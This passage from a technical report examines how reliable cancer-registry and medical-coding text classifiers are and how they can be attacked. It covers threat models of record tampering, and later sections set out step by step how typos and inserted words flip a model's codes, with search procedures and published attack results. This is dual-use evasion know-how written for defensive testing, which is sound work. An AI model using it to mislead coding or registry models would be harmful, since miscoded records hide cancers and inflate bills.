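*Label noise* means errors in the codes used to train or test a model. Random errors mostly make what the model learns less precise, while consistent errors lead it to learn a wrong rule. If the test labels contain the same consistent error, repeating it is scored as correct.

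Cancer registries are prone to this because they file codes by patient or tumour, while the model reads one report at a time, so somebody has to decide which of a patient's reports count as cancer reports. Toh and colleagues compared several ways of deciding, using 675,933 reports from 270,446 patients at a Thai referral hospital. One method counted only the reports that registrars had selected as confirming the tumour. Looser methods counted every report from a cancer patient, or joined all of a patient's reports into one document.

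The careful labels produced the best model for judging single reports, with an AUC of 99.89. (AUC is the chance, here in per cent, that a random case scores higher than a random non-case.) But on the registry's task of finding patients with cancer, models trained on these labels scored only about 92 to 93, against about 98 for models trained on the looser labels, so a tester who scored only single reports would have chosen the wrong model. To make the careful labels, registrars had picked out the reports that established the diagnosis. A referral hospital often has only later reports, such as a biopsy of a metastasis, and the models trained on the careful labels had learned nothing from those.

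### Damaged, over-long and unsuitable records

Scanning software can turn "carcinoma" into "carcin0ma" or run two words together. Like a rare misspelling, the result is missing from a whole-word model's vocabulary, so the model loses the word. A model that splits words into fragments receives an unfamiliar string of pieces. Researchers often clean test sets first, which can hide this weakness. For example, *SCRIPT* (2026), which used a language model to predict risk from scanned pathology reports, kept only reports that the software had converted without errors. Measuring the effect requires keeping the damaged reports and scoring them separately. Random typing errors can also serve as a control condition for deliberate edits.

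A length limit can also cut off an addendum that corrects the diagnosis. Kentucky's 3,000-word limit affected only 434 of the 418,166 reports in its test set (0.1%), but there were only 478 misses in the whole set, so a failure confined to long reports could still matter. Language models that read a patient's entire file reach their limits sooner. In the study by Fuchs and colleagues, the median file was 35,925 tokens even after the team restricted it by date and document type. Some files were too long for at least one of the five models, and the team left those patients out of every model's score, so the published accuracy excludes the patients with the longest records.

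Some of the records a model receives are of a kind it was not built to code. A classifier for tumour site will give a site even to a blood count, because its scores must add up to one. In a two-stage system, the first stage can pass unsuitable records to the second. *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions* (Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built for the cancer registry of Newfoundland and Labrador. The first stage separates cancer from non-cancer reports, and the second decides which cancers are reportable. The first stage has a precision of 88%, so about one in eight of the reports it passes on is not a cancer report. The second stage, however, was trained and tested only on cancer reports. Abstention helps with unsuitable records only if the model is less confident about them.

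### A Seattle model in Kentucky

Several of these causes combined at the Kentucky Cancer Registry. The developers of OncoID first trained it in Seattle, where complete sets of accepted and rejected reports were available. It was 98.6% accurate there, but in Kentucky it flagged so many non-reportable reports that reading them became a burden. Hands and colleagues trained the same type of network from scratch on local reports and compared the two versions on 418,166 reports held out of training.

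They built a *production-matched test set*, meaning held-out records sampled to resemble the stream the model will receive in use. The first part held reports that staff had linked to a registered cancer case, sampled so that every cancer site was present. The second held reports that a registrar had read and sorted but nobody had linked to a case. The third, about as large as the other two together, was a random sample, spread across laboratories, of reports that the Seattle model had rejected. Without this third part, the test set would have contained only reports that had already passed a filter, and few registries receive only filtered reports.

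| Part of the test set | False-negative rate, Seattle model | False-negative rate, Kentucky model | False-positive rate, Seattle model | False-positive rate, Kentucky model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a cancer case | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| Sorted by a registrar, not linked | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.816 | 0.265 |
| Rejected by the Seattle model | – | – | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Whole test set | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.183 | 0.097 |

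Local training cut misses by about two thirds and false positives by almost half. The false-positive rates in the first row are high, but that group contains few non-reportable reports, most of which concern people who do have cancer.

The overall false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of reports. Judging from the published rates, the third part seems to have contained about 209,000 reports. With half as many, the same Kentucky model would have had a false-positive rate of about 13% instead of 9.7%. A registry that copies this design has to get the proportions right, and Kentucky's own proportions change whenever a laboratory joins or leaves.

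The team sought the lowest false-negative rate that kept the false-positive rate below 10%, the most extra reading they would accept. They compared three versions of the model, which differed in how heavily training penalised a missed cancer. The version with no extra penalty had the best F1, 0.971, but missed about 3,700 reportable reports. The version with a 15-to-1 penalty missed 478 and raised 25,448 false alarms, roughly six additional false alarms for each additional report found. A 30-to-1 penalty would have found about 170 more reports, with around 50 more false alarms for each, but its false-positive rate of 12.8% exceeded the limit, so the team chose 15 to 1. The same rule works for choosing a threshold on one model's scores. The team applied it to the same test set that supplied the final figures, which matters little with three candidates and 418,166 reports but could make a model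 look better than it is in a small registry.

Most of the highest miss rates were in rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum. The miss rate was 0.0001 for breast cancer and 0.0005 for lung cancer. False-positive rates also varied between laboratories and were unrelated to how many reports each one sent.

#### What the label audit changed

To check the labels, two registrars independently reread 600 reports, 300 sampled from each label, and a third settled their disagreements. The registrars changed 62 reports from reportable to non-reportable and only one, a new diagnosis of chronic myeloid leukaemia, from non-reportable to reportable. These changes lowered the share of reportable reports from 0.500 to 0.398.

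The original labels came from a single registrar who worked fast and kept anything that might be a cancer, whereas the reviewers judged each report only on its text. The model had learned to do the same as the registrar and called 61 of the 62 reports reportable. If the audit's rates hold for the whole test set, the Kentucky model's false-positive rate is about 19% by the reviewers' stricter standard, twice the published rate. Its misses look less serious, because the team read 30 of the 478 and found nothing reportable in 26.

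#### The reports nobody read

The study's main weakness is the third part of its test set, which consists of reports that the Seattle model rejected. The test counts all of them as non-reportable, although no person had read any except the few that the audit sampled. If the Seattle model missed a cancer, the Kentucky model is marked correct for missing it too and is charged with a false alarm for finding it. The published false-negative rates therefore cover only reports that had passed an earlier filter.

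The audit offers a partial check because it happened to include 243 of the Seattle rejects, and the reviewers found no reportable cancer among them. That is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Among 209,000 reports, that would be some 2,600 cancers, over five times the 478 recorded misses, and would raise the Kentucky model's false-negative rate to about 2%. Nothing suggests that the true rate is that high, but to rule out a rate above 0.1%, registrars would have to read about 3,000 rejected reports and find no cancers.

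Hands and colleagues also found a fault outside both models. When they reran the unchanged Seattle model on reports it had rejected, it flagged 1.8% of them. Software updates and changes in the data that laboratories sent had altered the text extracted from the same messages.

### Language models on real pathology reports

The language models in the 2026 studies are better at finding the right general area than the exact code. *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports* (Arzideh, Hosch and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 21,364 reports from a German hospital, using the hospital's own computers. The best micro F1 for the exact ICD-O-3 site code was 71.6%, or 84.6% when only the first three characters had to match. For cell type, the figures were 34.7% and 77.8%. Macro F1 was far lower than micro F1, which usually indicates failure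 on rare diseases. The paper concluded that none of the models was ready to code without supervision.

Fuchs and colleagues tested five other models on the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina with one of seven common cancers. The models read pathology reports together with scans, operation notes and other documents, and filled in eight registry items without being given any examples. The best models had F1 scores of about 0.8 for grade, stage and laterality, and slightly lower scores for primary site and lymph node counts. They gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days about 85% of the time.

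Language models can also return something that isn't a code, which a conventional classifier cannot do. The two smallest models often gave a description or a variation on a code instead of the code. When the information seemed insufficient, the larger models more often left the answer blank, while the small ones tended to guess. One large model, GPT-OSS-120b, failed to return its answers through the required software function about a quarter of the time, and Fuchs and colleagues had to change the model's instructions. They repaired a few simple formatting errors and counted every other invalid answer as wrong, which is the right rule for a test. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

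High accuracy on each field can still leave most records with an error. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) had four models extract 25 fields from each of 1,113 oral cancer reports at an Indian hospital. The best, GLM-5.3-flash, got 98.6% of the fields right but only 73.3% of the reports entirely right. Tev1, a small model that picks from fixed options and gives each a probability, got 91.7% of the fields right and 10.0% of the reports entirely right. These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. For Tev1, 0.917^25 is about 0.11.

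Averages also hid very poor results on some fields. Tev1 found only 16 of the 33 tumours that reached the edge of the removed tissue. In 532 reports the surgeon had removed no bone, but Tev1 labelled every one "bone not involved", as if a pathologist had examined bone and found it clear. It was right on the bone question only half the time, though its average confidence was 85%. A second model, Nimble, got tumour stage right in 49% of reports when it received all 25 questions in one request, and did better with two at a time. A test would therefore be misleading if it used a different number of questions per request from the number used in practice.

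Moving a language model to another cancer may take less work than retraining a classifier, but the evidence is limited. Researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote instructions for pancreatic cancer and used them unchanged on 34 breast cancer reports. Mean accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7%, and accuracy on the detailed tumour type fell further, from 90.6% to 82.4%.

### Newer case-finding models

Classifiers that only have to find cancers perform much better, and many of their apparent errors come from missing reports or registrars' oversights. Toh and colleagues trained their models on earlier patients and tested them on patients with reports from 2020 onwards, so that the results would reflect changes in writing style. They then reviewed 100 cases in which the best model and the registry disagreed. In 45, the patient came from another hospital that held the diagnostic report, and the local reports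 showed nothing malignant. Another 41 were false alarms, mostly benign reports with many cancer terms or uncertain wording. Five were cancers that the registrars had missed. The other nine were true misses of conditions that registries count but that may not sound like cancer, namely benign tumours of the brain and nervous system, and myelodysplastic syndromes (a group of bone marrow disorders).

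In Newfoundland and Labrador, Simkin and colleagues retrained two language-based classifiers, one of them already trained on British Columbia's pathology reports. Each classifier processed a different part of the report, and the first stage of the system flagged a report if either classifier did. On 20,777 test reports, about a fifth of them cancers, the classifiers missed 48 and 54 cancers individually but only 24 when combined. The second stage missed 33 of about 3,500 reportable cancers. Because a report has to pass both stages, the whole system probably misses about 1.5% of reportable cancers, more than either stage misses alone.

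Simkin and colleagues also tested the system on reports from 2024, a year after the training data, and found similar performance. However, all 3,078 of the reports used to test the second stage were reportable, so the test could not detect false alarms. The results show that a model can work well in a new province after local training, but the team did not publish scores from before the retraining, so readers cannot tell how badly the model would have done without it.

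### A checklist for an ordinary reliability test

1. Write down the task, the version of the code list and the reporting rule in force. Recode or drop test records that follow an older rule.
2. Sample the test records at random from the current stream, as the text reaches the model. Keep scanned, misspelled, very long and irrelevant records in their usual proportions, and draw extra records for rare codes, to score separately.
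3. Keep every test patient out of the training data, and use a later period than the one the model learned from.
4. If an earlier filter removes records, have people read a random sample of what it rejected.
5. Have two human coders label the test records without seeing the model's answers, and a third settle their disagreements.
6. Fix the rule for choosing a threshold in advance, and apply it to records outside the final test.
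7. Run the exact system that will go into use, with the same text-extraction software, instructions and number of questions per request. Count invalid and missing answers as errors.
8. Report misses and false alarms by laboratory, code frequency, report format and length. Give the number of true cases beside each rate.
9. Read a sample of the disagreements, and separate the model's mistakes from wrong labels, missing documents and differences in coding practice.
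10. Save the test records with the model's answers to them, as the baseline for the adversarial test.

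## Who could alter the records, and what they would gain

A tester who knows how often the model errs on unaltered records still has to decide which alterations to try. A *threat model* narrows the choice. It is a short written description of someone who might interfere with the records, and it has six parts:

- the actor, a person or organisation with a reason to interfere;
- the goal, meaning the wrong code they want and what it would bring them;
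- their access, meaning what they can change and what they can see;
- their knowledge of the model;
- the limit on their changes, for example that every statement must remain true;
- the chance that somebody detects them.

A description of an attacker should be more specific than "hackers might manipulate the input," which is too vague to test. A usable version would be: "A billing clerk wants a higher-paying main diagnosis. She can reword a discharge summary and see the resulting code as often as she likes, but she knows nothing about the network, will not add a false diagnosis, and expects an audit once a year." A tester can turn this into a black-box attack that only rewords the summary, gets many tries per record, and succeeds only when the payment rises.

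*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides standard terms for most of these parts. An *integrity violation* makes the model give the answers an attacker wants. An *availability breakdown* keeps other people from using the model, and a *privacy compromise* reveals its training records or inner workings. Wrong codes are integrity violations, which an attacker can cause by changing a record that the trained model is about to code (*evasion*) or by changing what the model learns from (*poisoning*).

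The taxonomy also lists what an attacker might control: the incoming records, the training data and perhaps its labels, the model's parameters, or the source code. Some attackers can only submit queries. The taxonomy places *gray-box* attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for example the network's design but not its parameters. De Angeli and colleagues published the design of their registry network, so anyone who has read their paper has gray-box knowledge of it. The taxonomy does not sort attacks by the chance of detection, so a tester has to add that category.

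### Points of entry

The text of the record is the easiest thing to change. Hospitals use note templates that put the same phrases into thousands of records, so one edit to a template reaches all of them. One setting in an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note, can also change how every doctor's notes describe a condition. A July 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarised in National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding*, reported that the share of surveyed clinicians using AI for documentation and coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO found relatively few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect. A deliberate change could therefore pass for an accidental one.

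Patients write some of the record too, on intake forms and in messages to their doctors, and a scribe may write down what they say.

Laboratories send their reports to a registry through an electronic feed. Accidents have already altered the text that reached Kentucky's model, and someone with access to the feed could make similar changes on purpose. A third-party filter, like the one Kentucky used to have, is harder to check because registrars don't receive the reports it removes.

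The model's supplier controls its parameters and source code, often sets the confidence threshold, and can change all of them in an update. The remaining point of entry is the correction queue, where people who overrule the model can enter a wrong code directly. If developers later retrain the model on the corrections, those people also control some of the training labels.

### A hospital whose codes set its payment

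The hospital in this table is hypothetical. Its model codes discharge summaries, and insurers pay according to the codes. The detection entries are rough judgements, which testers should replace with judgements specific to their own hospital.

| Actor | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Limit on changes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers or a billing firm | Higher-paying codes | Templates, scribe settings, repeated queries | Black-box; more if they configure the model | Wording they could defend as true | Moderate: audits, data analysis, whistleblowers |
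| Software vendor | Proof that the product raises revenue | Model, threshold, source code | White-box | The model must still pass the customer's tests | Low at one hospital, higher across many |
| Coder or other insider | A bonus, less work or revenge | Draft notes, correction queue | Black-box, plus the coding rules | A few records at a time | Moderate: access logs, second coders |
| Patient | Insurance cover, a benefit or a hidden diagnosis | Forms, messages, spoken answers | Usually none | Own record only | Low unless a clinician checks |
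| Outside intruder | Ransom, disruption or stolen data | A stolen account or a compromised feed | Black-box; white-box if they copy the model | Changes must not alert staff | Depends on security monitoring |

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) were mainly concerned with the first row. They argued that money makes medicine an unusually attractive target. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on diagnosis codes, so some providers choose the codes that pay most, a practice called *upcoding*. Insurers spend millions to catch them. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could secretly influence that algorithm could then influence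 the payments. Insurers might also be tempted to influence it, since a missed diagnosis could spare them the cost of an operation.

They also gave technical reasons. Experts disagree about borderline cases, so a reviewer would struggle to prove that someone had tampered with one. Developers reuse a small number of network designs, which lets an attacker practise on a copy. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013, most American hospitals were still using ICD-9, which was published in 1978.

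The paper's experiments used medical images. A white-box attack, using changes too small for a person to see, cut one model's accuracy at detecting diabetic eye disease from 91.0% to zero. An attack prepared on a separately trained copy cut it to 0.01%. For skin cancer, the first type of attack cut accuracy from 87.6% to zero, and the second cut it to 37.9%. These figures don't apply to text, because any change to a word is visible.

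Finlayson and colleagues address text only by analogy. They suggest that an attacker could choose words that are "individually truthful but in combination yield anomalously high reimbursement". If a competent coder would also assign the expensive code, however, the text is not an adversarial example, and the dispute is about billing practice.

Hospitals have since acquired coding software of their own. A hospital doesn't need to deceive a model it can configure, because it can choose the version or threshold that earns the most. The 2018 scenario fits better where the payer runs the model. Indiana, for example, has started a 90-day pilot with the software company Oracle and CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicare. The pilot tests whether AI can flag suspicious bills to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, before the state pays them, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's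 Health Care Fraud Takedown Spotlights AI And Data Analytics* (2026). A dishonest provider would have a reason to learn what such a model lets through.

### Inflated codes in practice

Several large American cases from 2026 concern Medicare Advantage, in which private plans insure older people with public money. CMS pays each plan a fixed monthly sum per member, and more for members with severe diagnoses. Some plans pass a set percentage of this payment to the provider, as Mondaq's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny Of Medicare Advantage Providers* explains, so one unsupported code can increase what both receive.

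In August 2026 The Villages Health System, a provider group in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement. Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* describes how employees went back over old notes, sometimes more than a year after the visit, and proposed extra diagnoses. They sometimes also added wording about monitoring or treatment. In campaigns called "Sprints" they targeted particular diagnoses and approached doctors who had previously been willing to add them. The doctors had to accept each change. When the company's own coders later reviewed high-risk diagnoses from 2023, they found about 54% unsupported. An outside consultant who reviewed the retrospective coding found 23% unsupported.

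The insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle government allegations about its Medicare Advantage coding, according to TechTarget's *Aetna to pay $117.7M to settle Medicare Advantage false claims case*. The government alleged that Aetna searched patients' charts for codes to add but did not use the same results to report overpayments, and that it submitted morbid obesity codes for people with no body mass index to support them. The case arose partly from a lawsuit by a former Aetna coding auditor, according to National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series- Q1 2026* (2026). Outside firms can be involved too. Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits* reports a settlement over allegedly false diagnosis information that involved two companies that carry out health assessments, along with one company's founder.

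These settlements resolve allegations and do not establish guilt. The published accounts describe people adding diagnoses or leaving wrong ones in place, and none describes a deliberate attack on a model.

The evidence on AI-assisted coding concerns rising bills rather than attacks. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimated that more intensive hospital coding had cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that the association counted more than 55,000 additional cases in complex billing categories, worth about $11,800 each. The hospitals with the fastest growth coded more bowel operations as complex, although intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and length of stay were similar or lower.

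An earlier study, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, attributed $22 million of extra spending to more complex coding of maternity admissions. It linked the rise to AI mainly because it coincided with vendors' announcements and hospitals' reports of adopting the tools.

Insurers gain from lower bills, so their studies deserve the same suspicion as the hospitals' replies. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports vendors' claim that their tools correct years of under-documentation.

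A study at the University of California, San Francisco is more independent of both sides. It covered 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom used AI scribes. TechTarget's *Study* reports that scribe users billed 5.8% more units of work than non-users and saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the increase seems to come from billing more per visit. Insurers did not refuse scribe users' claims more often. However, the researchers had not yet tested whether the extra billing was accurate, and the doctors had chosen whether to use a scribe.

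Billing data alone cannot show whether a newly recorded illness is real or invented, because both look the same on a claim. A hospital can check its own model by having coders reread the records from a random sample of stays without seeing the model's codes. The tester should then count errors that raise the payment separately from errors that lower it. If 40 stays in 1,000 have a wrong billing category and 35 of those errors raise the payment, the model is biased towards revenue, whether or not anyone intended it.

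### A registry that receives reports from many laboratories

The registry in this second example is also hypothetical. It uses a model to find reportable cancers and code them.

| Actor | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Limit on changes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or its billing firm | Less paperwork; no payment for a code | Own templates and report feed | Usually none | Doctors must still be able to treat from the report | High if reports stop, low if wording changes |
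| Hospital with published ratings | Better survival figures | Notes and its own registry's submissions | Coding manuals | Codes must fit the treatment | Moderate: other records of the same tumour |
| Filter company or model supplier | Few false alarms, a renewed contract | Threshold, model, training data | White-box | The model must pass the registry's acceptance test | Low if nobody reads rejected reports |
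| Registrar or other insider | A shorter queue or revenge | Correction queue, training labels | Black-box, plus the model's best guesses | A few records or one rare code | Moderate: quality-control samples |
| Patient | Keeping a cancer off the register | Clinical history | Usually none | Cannot change the pathologist's diagnosis | Moderate: later reports |
| Outside intruder | Disruption or a false trend | A feed or a stolen account | Gray-box if the design is public | Monthly counts must look plausible | Moderate: checks with laboratories |

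There is a good case for ignoring most of this table. A registry pays nobody for a code, so a laboratory that disguised cancers in its reports would gain almost nothing and could mislead the doctors treating its patients. There are also simpler ways to get a false entry. A false diagnosis gets past human coders as well as software, and it still works after the next model update, when a carefully chosen wording may not. Staff at The Villages, for example, needed no knowledge of machine learning. Eight years after Finlayson and colleagues' warning, the enforcement cases above include no attack on a coding model, and there may never have been one. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a registry should spend its money on reading rejected reports instead.

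Defenders of adversarial testing reply that registry data affect money and reputations indirectly. A hospital with poor published survival figures would benefit if early non-invasive growths counted as invasive cancers, and a registry whose grant depended on complete counts would have a reason to keep doubtful cases. These incentives are plausible, but they are much weaker than a payment for each code, and none of the cases above shows anyone acting on them. They also mostly favour recording too many cancers, whereas missed cancers rank among the most harmful errors. The people most likely to benefit from missed reports are those who want less work, such as a filter company whose client complains about false alarms.

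The claim that small edits are harder to audit than false statements is only partly true, because auditors compare the code with the record and are good at finding codes that the record does not support. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined high-risk codes at an Alabama insurer. In 247 of 271 sampled enrollee-years (one member's records for one year), the medical records did not support the codes. The same check would catch a label-preserving edit, because the auditor would still arrive at the original code.

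The edit would hide intent, because a wrong code caused by an odd phrase looks like a software fault, while a false diagnosis can be traced to whoever wrote it. That could matter to a provider facing a fraud claim, since liability can depend on what the provider knew. The edit would be more useful for making a registry miss cancers, because a report marked non-reportable may never reach an auditor.

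The absence of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because an investigator who finds an unsupported code has little reason to test whether different wording in the record would have changed the code. But this doesn't mean attacks are likely.

Attacking a registry may also take less skill than it used to. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a written specification for a security audit of clinical prediction models, including evasion attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, and each run cost less than a dollar. But the agents had the model file, which a laboratory would not normally have, and the audited models predicted outcomes from structured patient data. The study shows that a known attack can be carried out cheaply, but it doesn't show that anyone can easily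 attack a text-coding model.

The most persuasive reason for a registry to test for this weakness is that ordinary text can trigger it by accident. Laboratories shorten "carcinoma" to "ca." for convenience, and once the abbreviation is in a template it appears in every report. Finlayson and colleagues note that adversarial examples occupy a comparatively small part of the possible inputs, which suggests that random changes would rarely produce one, but a laboratory's choice of wording isn't random. If a laboratory sends 2,000 cancer reports a year and a new template makes the model miss an extra 5% of them, the registry would miss another 100 reports a year.

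The two settings therefore need different tests. For the hospital, a tester should search each record for the truthful wording that pays most, because someone with a motive could do the same. For the registry, it makes more sense to take wordings that laboratories use, apply each one to all of a laboratory's reports, and count the cancers the model then misses. The registry should also check what its suppliers and insiders can change, since their access doesn't depend on finding wording that misleads the model.

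## How small changes to a report change its code

A coding model can represent two nearly identical spellings as unrelated numbers. A laboratory's innocent abbreviation can therefore have the same effect on the code as an attacker's deliberate typo.

### Why a few letters matter

A whole-word model replaces every word missing from its vocabulary with the same number. If a pathologist types "carcinmoa" and the vocabulary doesn't include that misspelling, the model gives it the number it would also give a misspelt "kidney" or a rare surname.

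A model that splits words into fragments might divide "carcinoma" into "carcin" and "oma", but the misspelling "carcinmoa" into "car", "cin", "mo" and "a". Its training records contained "carcin" followed by "oma" thousands of times, usually alongside a cancer code, but may never have contained the sequence produced by the misspelling.

Losing one word can change a report's code because a few words often account for most of the score. This is easiest to see in networks like the registry one described earlier, which keep only each filter's strongest response and take a weighted sum of them. The numbers below are invented, for a model that decides whether a report is reportable.

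| Source of the contribution | Original report | Typo in "carcinoma" |
|---|---|---|
| "infiltrating duct carcinoma" | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| "breast" | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| "lymph nodes" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "no evidence of" | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Fixed starting value | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total, z | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The model turns the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). The probability is 0.88 for the original report and 0.18 for the misspelt one, so a single typo causes the registry to miss the report.

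If the diagnosis appears twice, a typo in one copy changes nothing, because the filter still responds to the other. An attacker then has to either alter every copy or leave the true diagnosis alone and add words that point more strongly to another code.

### An attack as a search

A nine-letter word has 9 possible deletions, 8 swaps of neighbouring letters and up to 260 insertions. With substitutions from neighbouring keys, that makes roughly 300 typos. In a 1,400-word discharge summary, there are then about 10^16 ways to misspell three words. No attacker can try them all, so most attacks on text take a shortcut:

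1. Rank the words by their influence on the score for the correct code.
2. Take the most influential word and generate possible edits, such as typos or synonyms.
3. Run the model on each edited version and keep the edit that lowers the score most.
4. Go on to the next word, and stop when the code changes or the number of edits reaches the limit.

The attacker's access determines how the first step works. In a black-box attack, the attacker can delete one word at a time and resubmit the record:

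influence of a word = score with the word − score without it

This takes one query per word, plus one for the original. A white-box attacker can instead use the *gradient*, which measures how steeply the model's error would rise if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. One calculation gives the gradient for every word in the record.

Suppose the model splits words into fragments, and a black-box attacker may change three words of the invented breast report. The model classifies a report as reportable if its score is at least 0.50. Deleting "carcinoma" lowers the score most, followed by deleting "infiltrating".

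| Version of the report | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| "carcinoma" becomes "carcimoma" | 0.71 |
| "carcinoma" becomes "carcinom" | 0.64 |
| "carcinoma" becomes "carcinmoa" | 0.55 |
| "carcinmoa" kept, and "infiltrating" becomes "infitrating" | 0.43 |

The attack succeeds with two edits. With a whole-word model, all three misspellings of "carcinoma" would usually produce the same score, because the model treats each as the same unknown word.

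This search never undoes an edit, so it can miss a pair of changes that have little effect separately but a large effect together. If the search fails, a harmful edit may still exist within the limit.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it produces any wrong code, while a *targeted* attack must produce the code the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are generally harder, but a billing clerk who wants a diagnosis code that pays more needs one.

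### Typos in discharge summaries

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) ran a white-box search of this kind against a hospital coding model. They took discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and kept only the 50 most common ICD-9 codes. They trained two networks on 8,067 summaries and attacked the better one on 1,725 others.

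At each step, the attack picked the unchanged word with the largest gradient. It then generated every version of that word that could be made by inserting or deleting a letter, swapping letters, or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and kept the most harmful version. For comparison, a second attack picked words at random. The table gives top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-scoring codes that the hospital's human coders had also assigned.

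| Words changed per summary | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| Words chosen at random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

The summaries averaged about 1,400 words, so 30 typos affected roughly 2% of the text. The model had about three of its top five codes right before the attack and fewer than two afterwards. For one heart bypass patient, all five codes were right at first, but only one was right after 20 typos, such as "hypertnesion" and "conronary". The codes for the bypass itself, coronary disease and high blood pressure dropped out of the top five, and codes for a blood transfusion and an irregular heartbeat replaced them.

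Raja and Tuwani concluded from the random version that the model is somewhat robust to ordinary typing errors. That is plausible, but the random version does not simulate ordinary typing. It chose words at random but used the most harmful typo for each, which exaggerates the damage. However, real typists probably misspell "cholecystectomy" more often than "the", and the model's codes tend to depend on the long medical words. Real errors could therefore do more or less harm than the bottom row suggests.

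A white-box attacker could probably do more damage than the gradient row shows. The program kept the best typo for each word even if every candidate improved the model's answer, and in one summary top-5 precision rose from 0.4 to 1.0. A better program would have discarded typos that helped the model. The study also left out rare codes because attacking them seemed too easy. A model often recognises a rare code by a few keywords, so an attacker would only have to add or remove those keywords.

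### Three extra words in a pathology report

Adding words can do far more damage than misspelling them. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023) used 6,360 cancer pathology reports from a public American collection, each labelled with one of 25 cancer types. Their network has the same basic design as the registry network described earlier, with filters that cover three, four or five words at a time. They trained it on 80% of the reports and attacked it on the other 1,272.

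The researchers attacked the model by adding the name of a cancer type to every report, assuming that it had learned to rely on such names. This required no search and no access to the model. Before the attack, micro F1 was 0.962.

| Three copies of one word added | At the start | At the end | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "breast" | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.719 |
| "sarcoma" | 0.743 | 0.759 | 0.926 |
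| "lymphoma" | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.947 |

Each report has one label, so micro F1 is the same as accuracy. This means that adding three copies of "breast" to the end of the reports cut the number classified correctly from about 1,224 to 297, an attack success rate of at least 76%. "Breast" lowered accuracy the most because the network was biased towards breast cancer, one of the most common labels in the training data.

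Adjacent copies do much more damage than scattered ones because of the network's design. A filter that covers three words can respond more strongly to "breast breast breast" than to anything in a real report, but when the copies are scattered, it covers at most one "breast" among ordinary words. The damage also stops growing as copies are added. Micro F1 was 0.149 with either five or twenty copies at the end. Five copies already fill the widest filter, and the network keeps only the strongest response, so further copies have no effect.

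For a registry, the most worrying result may be the smallest edit. A single "breast" at the end lowered micro F1 to 0.800, which means about 206 more errors. Nobody is likely to type "breast" three times by accident, but a laboratory could easily add a footer that names its breast clinic. A single copy at a random place raised the number of reports that the model labelled as breast cancer from 134 to 359. (An appendix row that gives 0.405 for a single scattered "sarcoma" appears to be a misprint, since ten copies did much less damage.)

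Fatehi and colleagues also scrambled the letters of "breast", "sarcoma" and "lymphoma" wherever they occurred. All four ways of scrambling they tried gave a micro F1 of 0.923, because the model treated every scrambled word as the same unknown word. This score corresponds to only about 50 extra errors in 1,272 reports. But the model had originally assigned just 171 reports to those three cancers, so if most of the extra errors were among these, it miscoded a large share of them.

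### Transformer models and typing errors

The networks in both studies had whole-word vocabularies. Most later language models are *transformers*, which relate every word to the others in the text and usually split words into fragments. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, attacked four transformers trained on medical or scientific text. One, Bio-ClinicalBERT, had been trained on two million clinical notes.

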